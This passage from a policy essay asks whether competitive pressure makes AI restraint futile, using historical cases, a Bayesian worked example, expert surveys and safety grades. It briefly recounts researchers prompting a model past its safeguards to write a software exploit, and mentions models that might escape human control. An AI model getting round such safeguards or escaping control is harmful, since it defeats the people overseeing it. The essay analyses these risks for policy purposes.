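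The makers of the lead additive in petrol delayed its ban for decades but could not prevent it. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* points out that leaded petrol did its damage locally, so a country that banned it got cleaner air whatever its neighbours did. Countries lack that advantage with AI. CFCs harmed the whole planet, which made an international agreement much more important.

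Some countries have given up nuclear power at great expense. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, compares their choices. In the United States, regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and companies almost stopped building them. If cheaper reactors had replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, they would have saved about $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would have prevented thousands of deaths.

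Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all four of its plants. Germany decided to close its own after the Fukushima accident in 2011. By one estimate that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion. France, by contrast, gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. No treaty forced any of these choices, and governments can reverse them. Belgium repealed its own phase-out in 2025.

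| Technology | Profit at stake | Substitutes | Producers | Checking | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Small share of big companies' sales | Came once limits approached | A few chemical companies | Air samples, with a delay of years | Ozone hole |
| Cloning and germline editing | Little so far | Embryo screening | Any skilled clinic | Hard before a birth | One known breach |
| Leaded petrol | Large for the additive's makers | Other additives and better refining | Few additive makers, many refiners | Easy, by testing fuel | Slow poisoning |
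| Nuclear power | Billions a year for a country | Coal, gas, wind and sun | Few builders, all licensed | Easy, because plants are large | Three famous accidents |
| Frontier AI | Possibly trillions | Existing models, if the limit is only on new ones | A handful | Chips are countable, research is not | Hacking incidents with little damage |

### How much carries over to AI

Frontier AI resembles CFCs in two ways that help regulators. A handful of companies make it, and an accident could hurt every country, which gives governments a shared interest in a limit. Like nuclear power, it also needs large, expensive facilities. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine, whereas a reactor is easy to recognise even when half-built.

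Money is the biggest difference. When AI Impacts wrote that article, it put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion and thought people had resisted some larger temptations. Goldman Sachs now expects more than $7 trillion of spending in five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. The two figures are not quite comparable, but the temptation has clearly grown. AI Impacts' most serious doubt about its own cases is whether companies could have collected most of the benefits. The benefits of nuclear power, for example, are spread over everyone who breathes cleaner air, so no company could have collected most of them. AI companies, however, can charge for much of what they produce.

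Holding back may also be a greater disadvantage in AI than in nuclear power. Italy pays more for its electricity, but it did not drop out of a contest that only one country could win. Nuclear danger also grows roughly with the number of plants, so preventing most plants prevents most of the danger. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, preventing most such systems would still be inadequate.

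One mechanism in these cases might favour restraint. According to AI Impacts, regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and little blame for refusing something useful. Review boards therefore held back trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers to test covid vaccines, even though faster vaccines might have saved many thousands of lives. An AI regulator might become similarly cautious, but it could also be blamed for letting China get ahead, a pressure the review boards didn't face.

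*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the researcher who did these case studies, argues that existing institutions have already achieved long pauses, and that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread. If so, limiting the next generation of models is more likely to work than trying to recall models that people have already downloaded.

The cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because people chose them for involving some restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. Such a list would look the same whether societies had held back ten dangerous technologies out of twenty or ten out of a thousand. Only one of the four cases here has been fully investigated. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and human genetic engineering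 only as "plausible" examples and omits leaded petrol. Someone arguing that restraint fails could choose coal, tobacco and the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which grew in secret after the country signed a treaty against such weapons.

Even so, the four cases refute the claim that profitable technologies always win. They don't settle whether a technology this profitable can lose in a contest this close, and the conduct of AI companies is better evidence on that question.

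### What each view predicts

The table lists five things outsiders could observe. The two views disagree mainly about rules, so the observations about rules are the most informative.

| Observation | Futility view | Coordination view | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer bears a large cost while rivals continue | Rare and brief | Also rare without a common rule | Anthropic plans a delay of at least six weeks; its shares rose |
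| Share of computing power given to safety | Stays low or falls, even under rules | Rises when a rule or an auditor demands it | No comparable public figure |
| Time from finished training to release | Shrinks as rivals draw level | Grows when the law requires tests or approval | No regular public figure |
| Conduct before and after a rule binds | New documents, same pace | A change in pace or precautions near the starting date | Fuller safety frameworks; no measured effect on pace |
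| The law blocks a profitable model | Governments refuse to do it, or the company evades the block | Governments do it and the company complies | A US order in June, which Anthropic obeyed the same day |

Figures on the share of computing power given to safety would be especially useful, because Gan's results depend on that share and he assumed it was 5 percent. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. People familiar with the work later told reporters that the team doing it never received anything close to that, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Published figures would have let outsiders check the promise without relying on leaks. Regular reporting would also require agreement on what counts as safety research and what counts as product work.

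The time between the end of training and release is almost as hard to establish. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and it released the model about seven months later, in March 2023. For GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI described "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses before launch but did not say when training ended. Even complete dates could mislead, because a company may spend the time on marketing, and a model can be dangerous while only its developer's staff are using it.

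Evaluators working inside the companies could collect both figures. Their findings would do more to resolve the disagreement if both camps trusted them, but Mills reports doubts about some evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders.

Conduct before and after a rule takes effect is easier to compare when the rule has a starting date and a measurable target. When lead was removed from petrol, for example, blood tests showed the effect. New York's law takes effect in January, but a company could obey it fully without slowing down. If frameworks improve and the pace of research doesn't change, the result will be consistent with the futility view, but it will also be what the law's terms would lead anyone to expect, so a fair test needs a rule that limits speed.

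### The 18-day suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later, it received a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

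Anthropic thought the order was mistaken. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow way around its safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

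According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on June 30, and public access returned the next day.

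OpenAI also restricted a new model. At the government's request, it offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners before releasing it to the public on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A request is weaker evidence about law than an order, but this one suggests that the government did not intend to restrain only one competitor.

The suspension counts against the futility view. A government blocked one of the most advanced products in a very profitable industry, and the company obeyed within hours even though it disagreed and its rivals were still selling. Deliberate violations of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, which is a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million fine because executives cannot treat prison as a business expense.

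This case is a limited test, however. The government acted over hacking and national security, which states have always taken seriously, and nobody has yet used the law to block a model because it might pursue its own goals. The legal basis was also new. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order. The block stopped sales but left Anthropic free to train its next model.

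The 18-day suspension was also cheap for Anthropic. The company's reported growth implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If the suspension had cut sales by a fifth, a share invented for illustration, Anthropic would have lost about $460 million in revenue, compared with the earlier estimate of $8 billion for a three-month delay. A company that obeys an 18-day order might fight a six-month one in court or lobby harder to end it.

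### Why most of the record fits both views

Most of what companies and politicians have done about AI safety since 2023 is consistent with both views. Public statements are the clearest example. Suppose that 95 percent of companies that sincerely wanted a slowdown would endorse one, and that 80 percent of insincere companies would do so for the good publicity. An endorsement then raises the odds that a company is sincere by less than a fifth. It would be far better evidence if it came with a commitment that an insincere company would refuse to make, such as a deposit that the company loses if it speeds up.

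Government statements can mislead in the other direction, by understating how willing a government is to restrict AI. In September, President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and, as Mills reports, repeated that he would not slow AI down. Three months earlier, his administration had taken two leading models off the market.

Broken pledges are also weak evidence, because both views predict that a company will abandon a promise to pause alone once the promise becomes expensive. The coordination view attributes this to the lack of a common rule, which is the problem its supporters want to solve. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February therefore lowers confidence in voluntary promises much more than confidence in law.

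A leading company's call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence for either view, because the company would make it whether it feared an accident or wanted to protect its lead. The details of the proposal are more informative, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to support a limit on AI capability.

Failures to pass a law are somewhat better evidence, since they are more likely if the futility view is true. But the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and effective limits on lead came about 50 years after the deaths in New Jersey. Three years without a federal law on frontier AI is well within the time that successful regulation has taken. A law that takes 13 years may still come too late for AI, in which case the futility view would be right in practice.

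### A worked example with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. What matters is how likely the evidence would be if each view were true. For the futility view, F, the coordination view, C, and a piece of evidence, E, the rule is

P(F | E) = P(F) × P(E | F) / [P(F) × P(E | F) + P(C) × P(E | C)]

The probabilities here are illustrative. Someone who considers the futility view and the coordination view equally likely learns that a company has dropped a pledge to pause. They put the probability of this at 0.9 if the futility view is right and 0.7 if the coordination view is. The probability that the futility view is right then rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 0.56.

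They then learn that a government has blocked a profitable model and the company has obeyed. They give this a probability of 0.1 under the futility view and 0.6 under the coordination view. Their probability for the futility view falls to 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.263), or about 18 percent.

| Evidence | Probability if futility is right | Probability if coordination is right | Belief in futility afterwards |
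|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| A company drops its pledge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| A company obeys a block | 0.1 | 0.6 | 18% |

The obeyed block moves the estimate much further because the two views disagree so sharply about how likely it was. But 0.1 is probably too low a probability for what happened in June. Someone who believes in futility could say that governments will always act on an immediate threat to national security, and that an 18-day suspension cost little. If that argument raises the probability to 0.4, belief in futility ends at 46 percent, close to where it started. A probability nearer 0.1 would suit a six-month block imposed because a model might escape human control.

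It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. Four large developers have weakened their pledges to pause, and treating these retreats as independent events would raise belief in futility from 50 to 73 percent. But the companies watch one another, and some made their pledges conditional on what competitors did. If one company's retreat largely caused the others, the four together provide little more evidence than one, and belief in futility should rise only to about 56 percent.

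The example also assumes that one of the two views must be right. Someone could believe that binding rules will fail but that one careful developer can still improve the outcome, and neither piece of evidence would test that position well.

### What experts expect from competition

Expert surveys are another kind of evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks that AI could pose over the following five years. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

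Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, level with the other top-scoring risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated, on average, a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than human extinction.

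When the experts assumed that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to about 7 percent.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe as things stand | With pragmatic efforts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | About 7% | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | About 12% | 44% |
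| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | About 12% | 43% |

Saeri and colleagues caution that high estimates have more room to fall, so a large drop does not necessarily mean that a risk is easy to reduce. That cannot fully explain the result for competition, which started lower than the other two risks in the table but fell by a larger proportion. These experts seem to consider competition one of the easier risks to reduce, though the estimates are too uncertain to rank the risks exactly.

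This survey result supports only part of the coordination view. Experts answered on the assumption that governments and organisations would make an effort, but on the futility view that effort will be too weak or will not last. The survey also did not specify the measures or ask which would work, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a set of audits.

The participants were specialists in AI risk and had no proven record as forecasters. Many volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about, so they may be more worried than other experts. They answered before most of the events that now matter, including the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, the suspension of Fable 5 and the White House Accord. Repeating the survey could show whether those events changed their minds, which would be more informative than the original averages.

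### What safety grades measure

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on their conduct in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
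| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade did worse, and only Meta improved. No developer got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

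These grades can show whether companies' practices are improving and which companies do more than others. Anthropic leads on safety and, by Karpf's account, in the commercial race, so caution has not obviously ruined it, contrary to the simplest version of the selection argument. But its commercial success may explain its good grade, since a rich company can afford more safety staff.

The grades are less useful for judging whether rules work. Mistral, the only European developer in the Index, came last although the European Union has the strictest AI law. This is weak evidence that regulation achieves little, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Meanwhile, five American developers had published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which fits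 the coordination view's prediction about the effect of rules. The reviewers judged that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

Part of each grade also depends on what companies say or sign. The 37 indicators include answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could raise its marks on these without delaying a model, and one that slowed down quietly would get no credit for it. The institute publishes the Index twice a year and keeps most indicators the same, so it could add the two missing figures from the table of predictions and ask every company for them. Those figures are the share of computing power spent on safety and the time between training and release.
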